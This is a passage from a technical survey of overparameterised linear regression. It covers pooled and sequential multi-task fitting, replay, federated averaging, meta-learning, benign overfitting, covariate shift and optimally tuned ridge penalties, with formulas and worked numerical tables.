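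If all the data are available at once, the obvious course is to fit one model to the pool. The pool has N = nT samples when each task contributes n. Banayeeanzade and colleagues derive the exact error of the min-norm interpolator for any mixture of sample sizes. With equal sample sizes, their formula for the average error is

(1 − N/p)·S + (2NV/p)·[1 + N/(2(p − N − 1))] + Nσ²/(p − N − 1)

Here S is again the average signal strength, and V is the average squared distance of the tasks' true weights from their mean, w̄. (The original formula uses distances between pairs of tasks, which average 2V.)

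The middle term looks opaque, but some algebra turns the formula into something familiar:

V + (1 − N/p)·‖w̄‖² + N·[σ² + (1 − 1/p)V]/(p − N − 1)

The first term is the error that remains even if the model finds w̄ exactly, since one weight vector cannot match several different tasks. The rest is the large-model formula from earlier sections, with N samples, the signal of the average task, and a noise level of almost exactly σ² + V. A sample from task t has the label x·w̄ + x·(w_t − w̄) + ε. Because the input x does not identify the task, x·(w_t − w̄) acts on the fit like a random error with variance V.

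This moves the error peak to p = N, and the peak occurs even when the labels contain no noise, provided that the tasks differ. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also observe both effects.

The average of the eight perpendicular tasks has a signal strength of only 0.125, and V is 0.875. The errors for a small pooled model come from the approximation V + p(σ² + V)/(N − p − 1).

| p | Model for the pool of 400 | Error, σ = 0 | Error, σ = 1 |
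|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | small | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 500 | large | 4.43 | 8.47 |
| 2,000 | large | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 5,000 | large | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| any | zero predictor | 1 | 1 |

Pooling lowers the small model's error, which was 2.01 after sequential training, because the model now fits the average task instead of the last one. The large model, with 500 features, does much worse with pooling than with sequential training (an error of 8.47 against 2.06 at σ = 1), because 400 samples bring it close to its interpolation threshold.

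A large pooled model beats the zero predictor only if ‖w̄‖² is more than about p/(p − N − 1) times (σ² + V). Without noise and for very large p, this condition becomes ‖w̄‖² > V, so the signal the tasks share must exceed the disagreement between them. For task vectors of equal length at equal angles, this holds exactly when the cosine is above (T − 2)/(2(T − 1)), the same threshold as for sequences. The thresholds match because S − D, the usable signal in the sequential formula, equals ‖w̄‖² − V.

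For similar tasks, the error of the large pooled model falls and then rises as features are added. Banayeeanzade and colleagues simulate ten tasks of 50 samples, with a cosine of 0.92 between each pair. The formula gives a minimum noise-free error of 0.51, at about 690 features. Ten features that include all the relevant ones would give 0.07, so 0.51 is low only compared with other large models.

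Storing all the old data may be impractical, and a common compromise, called replay, keeps a few samples of each earlier task and mixes them into later training. Banayeeanzade and colleagues analyse two tasks of equal signal strength without label noise. If the model keeps b samples of the first task and then trains from zero weights on these and the n samples of the second, its average error is

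(1 − (n + b)/p)·S + (δ²/2p)·[n + b + 2nb/(p − n − b − 1)]

With 50 samples per task, 100 features and S = 1, storing 25 samples lowers the error from 0.55 to 0.43 when the divergence δ² is 0.2. When the tasks are perpendicular (δ² = 2), storing 25 samples raises the error from 1.00 to 2.04. The stored samples add signal, but they also bring the model closer to its interpolation threshold, where conflicting labels increase the error most.

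Replay neither helps nor hurts very large models much. With 1,000 features and a divergence of 0.2, the 25 stored samples lower the error only from 0.955 to 0.933. Banayeeanzade and colleagues infer that someone with limited hardware has to choose between storing more samples and storing a larger model. In the linear formulas the choice is easy, because at these sample sizes the larger model is closer to the zero predictor with or without stored samples.

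Another model continues from its old weights while it replays stored samples. At 100 features and a divergence of 0.2, its error is 0.33 without stored samples and 0.35 with 25. The old weights already contain most of what the stored samples could add.

### Averaging models across clients

Hospitals or phone owners may be unwilling to pool their data. In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends only the fitted weights to a server. The server averages them and returns the average as the starting point for the next round. *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives the error of this procedure in the Gaussian test bed. Each of the m clients gets n fresh samples every round, and the target is the average of the clients' true weights, w̄. V is again the average squared distance of these true weights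 from w̄.

If each client trains a small model to convergence, the error after any number of rounds is

pσ²/(m(n − p − 1))

Each client recovers its own true weights apart from noise. When the server averages these estimates, the deviations of the true weights from w̄ cancel exactly. Averaging also divides the noise by m. Further rounds bring no improvement because each client's solution does not depend on where it starts.

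For large models, let E₀ be the squared distance between the initial weights and w̄. The error after t rounds is

Cᵗ·E₀ + B·(1 − Cᵗ)/(1 − C), where C = r² + r(1 − r)/m

and B is the error that noise and client differences add in each round. The factor C shows what averaging does to the two parts of the lost signal. The spurious weights, which cost a single model r(1 − r)S, differ from client to client, so averaging divides that cost by m. The shortfall on the true weights, r²S, is common to all clients and remains.

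Differences between clients do not cancel completely in a large model, because each client's samples capture a different random part of its deviation from w̄. The size of this effect needs some care. The simplified formula that the paper prints gives differences a contribution of (n/p)V to B, but its general theorem leads to a smaller figure. In the general expression with equal sample sizes, each client's own deviation contributes, and together these terms make (n/p)V/m. The products between different clients add up to −(n/p)²V/m, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The remaining terms vanish for the same reason. So

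B = nσ²/(m(p − n − 1)) + (n/(mp))·(1 − n/p)·V

The printed coefficient is too large by a factor of m/r. Calculating the averaged weights' error directly also gives the smaller coefficient. The paper's conclusion that extra features reduce the effect of client differences holds with either coefficient for p above 2n.

With the corrected B, the error after many rounds simplifies to

[σ²·p/(p − n − 1) + rV]/(m + (m − 1)r)

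The error no longer depends on the initial error E₀, so enough rounds remove the drift towards the zero predictor, as Ju, Yang and colleagues emphasise. With ten clients, 50 samples each, σ² = 0.25, V = 0.25 and a signal strength of 1, a 500-feature model has an error of 0.028. This is lower than the 0.039 of a 30-feature model but higher than the 0.006 of a ten-feature model. If clients do not differ, a sufficiently large model beats any small model with more than about n/3 features, compared with n/2 for a single client.

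Reducing the initial error takes a lot of data because every round uses new samples. The 500-feature model needs about 23 rounds, or 11,500 samples, to reduce it to 1 per cent of its original size, and a 2,000-feature model needs about 96 rounds, or 48,000 samples. By then, both have been trained on about 24 samples per feature, so they are overparameterised only within a round. If p grows without limit, the paper's condition requires the number of rounds to grow faster than p for the initial error to vanish. A small model that refits from scratch each round leaves nearly all of this data unused, and its error would be close to zero if it combined the data from every round.

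The dilution of noise also depends on each client training to convergence. If clients take a single gradient step per round with a fixed step size, the long-run error rises with the number of features, according to the paper's formula. In the example above, with a step size of 0.1, the error rises from 0.028 with 500 features to 0.133 with 2,000. When clients train to convergence, it is 0.028 with 500 features and 0.027 with 2,000.

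### Learning a starting point for new tasks

Meta-learning uses many training tasks to find starting weights from which a model can adapt quickly to a new task. A popular method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), takes one gradient step on a few samples from each training task, then chooses the starting weights that minimise the error after that step on other samples, called validation samples. Ju, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Theoretical Characterization of the Generalization Performance of Overfitted Meta-Learning*, study the min-norm version of this fit when the tasks' true weights vary at random around a mean w₀ with total variance ν².

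For models with many more features than validation samples, they prove an upper bound on the squared distance between the learned starting weights and w₀. If M is the total number of validation samples, the bound is approximately

(1 − M/p)·‖w₀‖² + M·(c₁σ² + c₂ν²)/(p − c₃M)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ stay roughly constant. Variation between tasks again plays the part of label noise, so the error can fall as features are added even when σ is zero.

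The paper's clearest example has ten tasks with three validation samples each, no label noise, ‖w₀‖² = 100 and ν = 60. The starting weights are closer to w₀ with 1,000 features than with five, although the five are exactly the relevant ones. But ν² is 3,600, or 36 times the shared signal ‖w₀‖². The gradient step is so small that the problem is almost a pooled regression on 30 samples, and the pooled formula gives an error of about 208 with 1,000 features, compared with 100 for weights of zero.

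The 1,000-feature model starts from a better point, but the five-feature model has the lower error after adapting to the new task, which is the error that matters in the end. The paper shows that the best single gradient step on k noise-free samples of the new task leaves a share (p + 1)/(k + p + 1) of the error. With ten samples, that is 38 per cent for the five-feature model and 99 per cent for the 1,000-feature model. Before adaptation, the error includes the new task's own distance from w₀, which averages 3,600 if the new task varies as much as the training tasks. The five-feature model therefore finishes at roughly 1,650 and the 1,000-feature model at about 3,770.

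*Understanding Benign Overfitting in Gradient-Based Meta Learning* (Chen, Lu and Chen, 2022) finds that greater differences between tasks, including differences in the variances of their features, make harmful overfitting more likely, and that MAML is more prone to it than fitting one shared model to all tasks. This sounds like the opposite of what Ju, Liang and Shroff found, but they examined whether the error falls as features are added, and it has more room to fall when the problem is noisier. Chen, Lu and Chen examined how far the error ends up above the best achievable, and extra variation between tasks can only increase that gap.

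## Uneven features and shifted inputs

In the Gaussian test bed, a large model drifts towards the zero predictor because all features vary equally, so the inputs don't indicate which features carry signal. Real features vary by very different amounts. In photographs, overall brightness differs far more from image to image than the fine grain of any one patch. If the signal lies in the features that vary most, a large model can keep nearly all of it while spreading the fitted noise across the weak features, where it has little effect on predictions. That noise can cause larger errors if the inputs shift so that the weak features vary more.

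### Counting the weak directions

The covariance matrix of the features contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. If the features are independent, these directions are the features themselves. We write the eigenvalues as λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and the true weight in direction i as wᵢ.

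When the features have unequal variances, the excess error replaces the model error. It is the test error minus σ² and equals the sum of λᵢ(ŵᵢ − wᵢ)². The zero predictor's excess error is the sum of λᵢwᵢ².

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, use two effective ranks to count the directions that remain after the k strongest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}

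R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

The rank r_k is unrelated to the unfitted share r. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If the variances are unequal, both ranks are smaller than that number, and r_k never exceeds R_k. When each eigenvalue is half the one before, r_k is 2 and R_k is 3 for every k, even with infinitely many features.

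### When fitting the noise does little harm

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, noise adds

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the min-norm interpolator's excess error. The first part is roughly what a small model pays to estimate k* weights. The second is the price of fitting the labels exactly, spread over the weak directions. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

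Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero as n grows even though the model fits noisy labels exactly. Bartlett and colleagues show that this happens when k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all go to zero. The number of strong directions, k*, must therefore be much smaller than n, and the effective number of weak directions, R_{k*}, must be much larger than n. The total variance divided by the strongest direction's variance, r₀, must also be much smaller than n.

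A cost comparison explains why the last condition rescues the signal. Suppose that a strong feature has variance λ and that the weak features have a total variance of W. Producing a pattern of unit length in the n training labels takes a squared weight of about 1/(nλ) through the strong feature and about 1/W through the weak ones. The min-norm rule splits the work so that the sum of squares is smallest, which gives the strong feature a share of

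nλ/(nλ + W)

When all variances are 1, W is close to p, and the share falls towards zero as features are added. If the total W stays well below nλ, the share stays near one however many weak features there are. The limit of a growing model is then a useful predictor and not the zero predictor. (In effect the weak features act as a ridge penalty of strength W, a view that the next section develops.)

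The weak features fit nearly all of the noise, with squared weights that sum to about nσ²/W. If there are m weak features, each with variance W/m, these weights add about nσ²/m to the excess error. Adding more weak features therefore reduces the error from noise. Reducing their variance protects the signal but doesn't change the error from noise, because W cancels.

Counting all p features would therefore be misleading. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², r_k is about k + 1.5, so it does not exceed n until k is about n, and the noise stays harmful even with infinitely many features. With a fixed covariance and infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues find that benign overfitting needs a very particular decay. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/(i^a·(ln(i + 1))^b), a must be exactly 1 and b must exceed 1. With b = 2, both parts of the noise term shrink like 1/ln n, so increasing the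 sample size from a thousand to a million only halves them.

The conditions for benign overfitting are less strict when the number of features, p, is finite. Bartlett and colleagues consider inputs whose covariance eigenvalues decay rapidly, plus a small, equal variance in each of the p directions, as measurement error would add. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small in n.

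### Five strong features and five thousand weak ones

Hastie and colleagues derived the large-sample error for uneven features. To use it, choose κ so that the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) over all directions equals n. The fit then keeps a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of each true weight on average. With q as the sum of the squares of these shares divided by n, the excess error is

[Σ λᵢwᵢ²·(κ/(λᵢ + κ))² + σ²q]/(1 − q)

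When every λᵢ is 1, this reduces to the test bed's rS + σ²(1 − r)/r.

In an example with 50 samples and σ² = 0.25, five strong features with variance 1 carry the whole signal, S = 1, and 5,000 weak features have no effect on the label. A small model fitted to the five strong features has an error of 0.028, compared with 1 for the zero predictor.

| Variance of each weak feature | Total weak variance W | Share of strong weights kept | Large model's excess error |
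|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 9% | 0.838 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49% | 0.278 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 90% | 0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.030 |

All five large models have 5,005 features and fit the noisy labels exactly. The top row is the test bed, and the models in the last two rows nearly match the small model. A large model can even slightly outperform the small one, because a little shrinkage of the strong weights helps. With 50,000 weak features and a total weak variance of 1, the same formula gives an error about 2 per cent below the small model's.

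If 100 of the 5,000 weak features hold nearly all of a total weak variance of 0.5, the model still has 5,005 features and the same W as in the last row. But R₅ falls from 5,000 to about 100, and the error rises from 0.030 to 0.25.

The large model's advantage here is that the analyst doesn't have to identify the strong features, because their higher variance leads the model to rely on them. Many analysts routinely rescale every feature to unit variance before fitting, which would remove this advantage. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions of ordinary least squares, but it would move this large model from the fourth row of the table to the first and raise its error from 0.035 to 0.993.

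The error also depends on which features carry the signal. If the weak features in the fourth row carried it, the fit would keep less than 1 per cent of their weights, and the error would again be close to the zero predictor's.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives a compact guarantee for such cases. Apart from factors that approach one when the strong directions are few and the weak ones numerous, the test error, noise included, is at most

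(σ + ‖w*‖·√(W/n))²

For the fourth row, the bound is 0.67 and the actual test error is 0.285, so the bound holds but is loose at this sample size.

### Shifted inputs and the two models

Let τᵢ be the variance in direction i at test time, which under covariate shift can differ from λᵢ. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the exact expected error of a small model that contains every relevant feature:

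σ²·Σ(τᵢ/λᵢ)/(n − p − 1)

The noise variance of each fitted weight is inversely proportional to λᵢ, the feature's variance in training. The weight's contribution to test error is that noise variance multiplied by τᵢ, the feature's variance at test time. A feature that barely varied in training but varies widely at test time can therefore dominate the error from noise.

The noise fitted by the large model lies in the weak directions. In the fourth row of the example, we can multiply the test variance of every weak feature by the same factor and leave the strong features unchanged.

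| Weak features' test variance | Small model, 5 strong features | Large model, 5,005 features |
|---|---|---|
| as in training (0.001) | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 10 times as large | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 100 times as large | 0.028 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.028 | 2.39 |

In the last row, the weak features vary as much as the strong ones, and the large model's error is more than twice that of the zero predictor. The small model has no weights on the weak features, so their variance cannot affect it.

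The small model is safe from the shift only if it leaves out the weak features. If just one is added to the five strong ones, its fitted weight has a noise variance of 0.25/(0.001 × 43), or 5.8. If the feature's variance then rises to 1 at test time, it adds 5.8 to the error, more than twice what all 5,000 weak features add to the large model. This happens because ordinary least squares doesn't limit the weight on a weak feature, whereas the min-norm rule spreads the fit over many features with small weights.

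### Shifts that help and shifts that harm

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove bounds for the min-norm interpolator when training and test inputs share the same directions and only the variances differ. If r_k is large enough compared with n, the noise term is, up to constant factors,

σ²·[(1/n)·Σ_{i≤k} τᵢ/λᵢ + n·Σ_{i>k} τᵢλᵢ/(Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)²]

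For the signal, let W be the total training variance beyond the first k directions. The lower bound on the loss, averaged over random signs of the true weights, is of order

Σ_{i≤k} τᵢwᵢ²/(1 + nλᵢ/W)² + Σ_{i>k} τᵢwᵢ²

The upper bound replaces each squared true weight with the squared length of the whole weight vector and drops the square in the denominator, which leaves a gap between the two that can be wide. Mallinar and colleagues therefore build their classification on the noise term, which dominated the error in their simulations. (Model shift adds a separate term, which extra features cannot reduce in these bounds.)

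Suppose that the shift multiplies every strong variance by α and every weak one by β. The noise term becomes σ² times

α·k/n + β·n/R_k

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if it makes the error lower than on unshifted data, and malignant if it makes the error higher. The shift is beneficial if α and β are both at most one and not both equal to one, and malignant if they are both at least one and not both equal to one. When one factor is above one and the other is below, the effect depends on the degree of overparameterisation. With only mildly more features than samples, n/R_k is large and the weak directions determine whether the shift is beneficial. With severe overparameterisation, n/R_k is negligible and the strong directions determine this, as they would for a small model.

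One simulation has 60 samples, ten strong directions and a shift that doubles the variance of the strong directions and cuts that of the weak ones to a tenth. The shift helps just beyond the interpolation threshold and harms in much larger models. It switches from helping to harming at 324 weak directions according to the rule above, and at about 225 according to the large-sample formula, which keeps the constants.

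Total input variance is a poor predictor of whether a shift will hurt performance. Mallinar and colleagues confirmed the predictions below in another simulation, with 500 samples, 70 strong directions of variance 1 and 4,830 weak ones of variance 0.005.

| Strong variances multiplied by | Weak variances multiplied by | Total input variance | Noise term, as a multiple of σ² | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
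| 1 | 1 | 94.2 | 0.244 | no shift |
| 1.125 | 0.65 | 94.4 | 0.225 | beneficial |
| 0.875 | 1.35 | 93.9 | 0.262 | malignant |

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation makes the interpolator more robust, because the weak variances can grow by any factor well below R_k/n before the noise term becomes large. This holds for proportional changes. With ten times as many weak features and the same total variance, a given percentage increase in their variances would do a tenth as much damage. But the squared weights on the weak features would still have the same sum, so raising each of their variances to 1 would do as much damage as it did with fewer features.

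Extra features give no protection against shifts in the strong directions, because the term α·k/n does not depend on R_k. A small model that uses only the strong directions incurs the same term. A beneficial shift therefore improves the large model relative to its own performance on unshifted data, but the small model may still have the lower error.

### Blurred and noisy photographs

Mallinar and colleagues tested the classification on images, where neither the linear model nor the shared directions hold exactly. They trained the min-norm interpolator to tell dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using the 3,072 pixel values as features. They then tested it on CIFAR-10C, a version with added corruptions. Blurring lowers the variance of fine detail, which makes up the weak directions, and random pixel noise raises it. As predicted, the model did better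 on blurred images than on clean ones and worse on noisy ones.

With 2,000 training images and no mislabelled examples, the excess classification error was 0.303 on blurred images and 0.467 on noisy ones, where random guessing gives an error rate of 0.5. Using only 500 training images reduced the errors to 0.252 and 0.313. Mallinar and colleagues attribute the improvement to overparameterisation, but they varied the number of images and kept the features fixed. The result therefore shows that having nearly as many samples as features is harmful, but not that adding features to a given data set helps.

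They also applied blur and noise together, which lowered the variance of the strong directions and raised that of the weak ones. This improved accuracy with 500 training images and reduced it with 2,000. (One passage in their text swaps the two sample sizes, but the number of pixels is fixed, so the smaller sample is the more overparameterised case.) In the opposite experiment, they added noise to the 200 strongest directions of blurred images. This harmed the severely overparameterised model and helped the mildly overparameterised one, again as predicted.

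Linear models trained on more images than pixels behaved like ordinary small models, and their error on shifted images fell as the training set grew. But on noisy images they were close to random guessing, so they were not robust either, presumably because they included every pixel and hence all the weak directions.

The same pattern held for neural networks only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training samples. With 200 samples, three-layer networks of any width followed the linear predictions on 2,000-dimensional inputs. On 20-dimensional inputs, both kinds of shift raised the error, even though the networks had far more weights than samples. A network with 11.7 million weights, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, also did worse on blurred images than on clean ones.

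### Source inputs with a wider spread

A covariate shift between source and target data can reduce the error of transfer learning, which Kim and colleagues call a free-lunch shift. Their method fits the source data with the min-norm rule and then fine-tunes on a few target samples. They prove that if the source covariance is α times the target covariance, with α above 1, and the true weights and label noise are unaffected, the signal part of the error is the same as without the shift, while the extra noise from the source is divided by α.

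Stretching every source input by √α doesn't change the directions the samples span, so the fit retains the same part of the signal. The weights now have √α times the effect on the labels, so fitting the same noise takes a weight change smaller by a factor of √α.

In the earlier example with 100 features, 50 source samples, 12 target samples and a divergence of 0.2, the fine-tuned model's error was 0.79. If the source inputs have four times the variance, the error falls to 0.62. The best number of source samples rises from 43 to 71, and with 71 samples the error is 0.55.

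Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker version in which only the strongest directions of the two tasks need to line up, but its guarantee applies to upper bounds on the error, not the error itself. They simulated three sources whose directions were all misaligned with the target's. Fine-tuning from one of these sources gave a worse model than training on target data alone, but after the rescaling, that source was roughly harmless.

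The gain also occurs in small models, where the formula shows that quadrupling the source variances divides the noise term by four. In any experiment that measures a slope, spreading the inputs more widely gives a better estimate. Changing the units of the source data does not produce the gain, because it changes the true weights in the opposite proportion and so introduces model shift.

### More random features, smaller gaps

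Tripuraneni and colleagues study random-feature models, which can be enlarged in another way. These models pass the inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, then fit only the final weights. The modeller can add features without collecting more inputs, because each new feature is another mixture of the same inputs. The new features therefore don't dilute the signal as irrelevant ones would.

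For Gaussian inputs and a linear true relation, the error can be derived in the limit where the input dimension, the number of random features and the number of samples grow in proportion. Suppose the training and test inputs have the same overall variance and the regression is unregularised. Past the interpolation threshold, the error on shifted data then falls or stays level as features are added, and so does the gap in error between harder and easier shifts. A shift is harder if it moves test variance towards directions that varied little in training.

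As the number of random features varies, the error on shifted data is provably a linear function of the error on unshifted data, with a slope of at least one for hard shifts. This relation fails for small models. Image classifiers show a similar linear relation between accuracy on original and shifted test sets.

These theorems compare large models with larger ones. The example below compares a large model with a small one, using half as many inputs as samples and a signal strength of 1. A third of the inputs have variance 2 in training and the rest have variance 0.5, and all have variance 1 at test time. The small model is ordinary least squares on the raw inputs. The large one has infinitely many random features and uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The formulas of Tripuraneni and colleagues give these errors on noise-free labels. In the unshifted column,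 all inputs have variance 1 in both training and test.

| Noise level σ² | Model | No shift | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | small, raw inputs | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | large, random features | 0.117 | 0.162 |
| 1 | small, raw inputs | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | large, random features | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The large model has lower error when σ² exceeds about 0.13 without the shift and about 0.11 with it. So this shift favours the large model only slightly, and noise matters far more. The small model's error is proportional to the noise, while noise affects the large model less because it shrinks its weights.

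### Large shifts in the weak directions

The bounds of Mallinar and colleagues require training and test inputs to share the same directions. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows any test covariance. Its bound has the same two parts, one for the strong directions and one for the weak. The training inputs must have many weak directions of similar size, but the test inputs need not. At test time, only the overall size of the variance in the weak directions matters, not how it is distributed among them, because the fitted noise is spread so evenly.

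When this overall size is large, ridge regression does poorly however its penalty is tuned. Tang and colleagues construct a case where the training inputs have a few strong directions of variance 1 and about √n weak ones with variances of order 1/√n, and every test variance is 1. Ridge regression can reach an error of order 1/n on test data that vary only in the strong directions, but on the shifted data its error is at least of order 1/√n for every penalty strength.

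Principal component regression does better. It uses half of the data to estimate the k directions in which the inputs vary most, then runs ordinary least squares on those directions with the other half. In the same case its error is of order 1/n, provided the signal lies entirely in the strong directions. With 10,000 samples, the two rates differ by a factor of 100, constants aside. The model is small, its features are chosen from the data, and it succeeds because it puts almost no weight on the weak directions. Unlike an interpolator, it doesn't need many weak directions to dilute the noise. However, it has trouble separating the strong directions from the weak ones when their variances are close.

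### When the small model contains the truth

For a small model that includes every relevant feature, plain least squares is hard to beat even under covariate shift. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, which for linear regression with Gaussian noise is ordinary least squares. They use only source data. In the linear case their bound on the error is of order

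σ²·Σ(τᵢ/λᵢ)/n

apart from a logarithmic factor, which agrees with the exact formula above when n is much larger than p. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case over nearby true weights.

The result counts against importance weighting, a common remedy that gives more weight to training samples that resemble the test data. Ge and colleagues show that the weighting is unnecessary and wastes data when the model can represent the true relationship.

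A large model can still beat a small one despite their guarantee, for two reasons. The guarantee applies only once the sample size exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of features, so it is of little use for a small model with 45 features and 50 samples. It is also a worst-case rate, so shrinkage can still help when the signal is weak, which is why the random-feature model could win at σ² = 1.

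Ge and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the model class contains the true relation, because modern models have enough parameters to represent almost any relation. But their proof requires the training data to have a single best fit. An overparameterised model has infinitely many best fits, so the theorem does not cover the models used to justify the assumption.

If the small model omits something relevant, its best weights depend on where the inputs lie. For example, if price rises with floor area along a curve and the model fits a straight line, a line fitted to small flats has the wrong slope for large houses, even though the curve is the same for both. Ge and colleagues prove that least squares is then no longer optimal, and that importance weighting is the best method in certain worst cases, provided that no kind of input is vastly more common at test time than in training.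 Importance weighting does not help a large model. The model already matches every training label, so gradient descent reaches the same model weights whether or not the samples are reweighted, as Tang and colleagues note from earlier work.

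## Does the advantage survive tuned regularisation?

Most comparisons so far have been between ordinary least squares and the min-norm interpolator, neither of which has a setting to tune. This may overstate the large model's advantage, because its redundant features help by shrinking the fitted weights, and ridge regression can do that directly for a model of any size. A fairer comparison would tune the ridge penalty separately for each model.

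### The best penalty and the error it leaves

Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

‖y − Xw‖²/n + λ‖w‖²

where λ is the penalty strength. Many papers leave out the division by n and quote L = nλ instead.

Ridge regression treats each direction in weight space separately. Along a direction where X has singular value s, the fit keeps a share s²/(s² + L) of the true weight. In the Gaussian test bed the squared signal averages S/p per direction, so the expected squared error along this one is

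(L²·S/p + σ²s²)/(s² + L)²

The first term in the numerator comes from lost signal and the second from fitted noise. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives L = pσ²/S, or

λ = (p/n)·(σ²/S)

The singular value has dropped out, so one penalty is best for every direction at once. The error along the direction is then σ²/(s² + pσ²/S). Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove this for every n and p. For large n and p, Hastie and colleagues give the sum over all directions in closed form. With γ = p/n and the best λ, the model error is

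S·[√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)]/(2γ)

The table applies it to two cases with 50 samples and S = 1 where the large model had the lower error without a penalty.

| σ | Features | Error without penalty | Best λ | Error with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 1.01 | 0.081 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 73 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.02 | 800 | 0.999 |

Tuning reverses both results because it improves the small models much more than the large ones. The small models had kept all of the signal but fitted too much noise, which a penalty can reduce. The large models are missing signal from directions that the training data never covered, and no penalty can restore it.

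*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that, for large n and p, the prediction error of optimally tuned ridge regression never falls as p/n rises, if the signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed. Adding irrelevant features raises p without changing the signal, so it can't reduce a tuned model's error.

### Why the peak disappears

The peak came from directions with singular values s near zero, where fitted noise adds σ²/s² to the error. With the best penalty, the error along any direction is at most S/p, so the total is at most S, and the tuned model is never worse on average than predicting zero. In the example with σ = 0.3 and p = n = 50, the expected error is about 0.26 with the best penalty and infinite without one.

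Nakkiran and colleagues also conclude that the tuned error never increases with n, because adding a sample cannot lower any singular value s of X, and σ²/(s² + pσ²/S) falls as s rises. The same holds for any fixed penalty above the best one. They found that tuning removed the peak in random-feature classifiers of clothing images and largely removed it in convolutional neural networks.

The guarantee requires noise of constant size. In a counterexample by Nakkiran and colleagues, each sample activates one of two features. The label is 1 when the common feature is active. The rare feature is active in 2 per cent of samples, and the label is then pure noise of ±20. With the best penalty, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one sample to above 8.179 with two, because the same penalty applies to both the clean feature and the noisy one. The increase is tiny, and the example is artificial.

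Klishin and colleagues found that, in their reconstructions of sea-surface temperature, a penalty based on the expected noise also removed the error spike in every set-up they tried.

### Weak features as a hidden penalty

The min-norm interpolator is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and ridge regression uses the same formula with L added to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ. *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020) proves that adding random features can have the same effect. If we append q columns of independent random numbers, each with variance W/q, every diagonal entry of XXᵀ gains a sum of q squares, which approaches W as q grows, and the gains off the diagonal average out to zero. The min-norm fit to the enlarged data therefore approaches ridge regression on the original features with L = W. In a simulation with 64 samples and 50 real features, about 200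 random columns were enough to bring the fit very close to ridge regression.

A model with many weak features thus already carries a penalty of about W, their total variance. If k strong features of unit variance hold the signal, they need a penalty of kσ²/S. The best extra penalty is then

kσ²/S − W

as *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) also finds. This is negative when the weak features already shrink the weights too much. A negative penalty makes the fitted values on the training data overshoot the labels, which undoes part of the shrinkage.

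The earlier example of uneven features had 50 samples, five strong features with S = 1, 5,000 weak ones and σ² = 0.25. The best penalty for the strong features is 1.25. When each weak feature has variance 0.01, W is 50, and the formula gives an extra penalty of about −49, but it assumes infinitely many weak features. With 5,000, the large-sample error formula for uneven features puts the best value near −35, which lowers the excess error from 0.278 to 0.112. Least squares on the five strong features alone has an excess error of 0.028, so a negative penalty removes only part of the error that the weak features add.

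Kobak and colleagues predicted ten clinical measurements on 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly gave the lowest error. With all the genes, the smallest penalty tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements and close to the lowest for four more.

They reproduced this in a simulation with 64 samples and equally correlated features, all with the same true weight. The best penalty turned negative at about 600 features and reached L = −150 at 1,000. But the gain was slight by the large-sample formula, which gives an excess error of 0.257σ² with no penalty and 0.243σ² at L = −150.

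Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020), in *Asymptotics of Ridge(less) Regression under General Source Condition*, prove that fitting the training data exactly can beat every positive penalty even with noisy labels, provided that the true weights are larger in the high-variance directions and the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough. Patil and colleagues prove that without distribution shift the best penalty is never negative when p is below n. When a large model needs no penalty, its weak features therefore already shrink its weights by about the right amount.

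### Tuning under a shift

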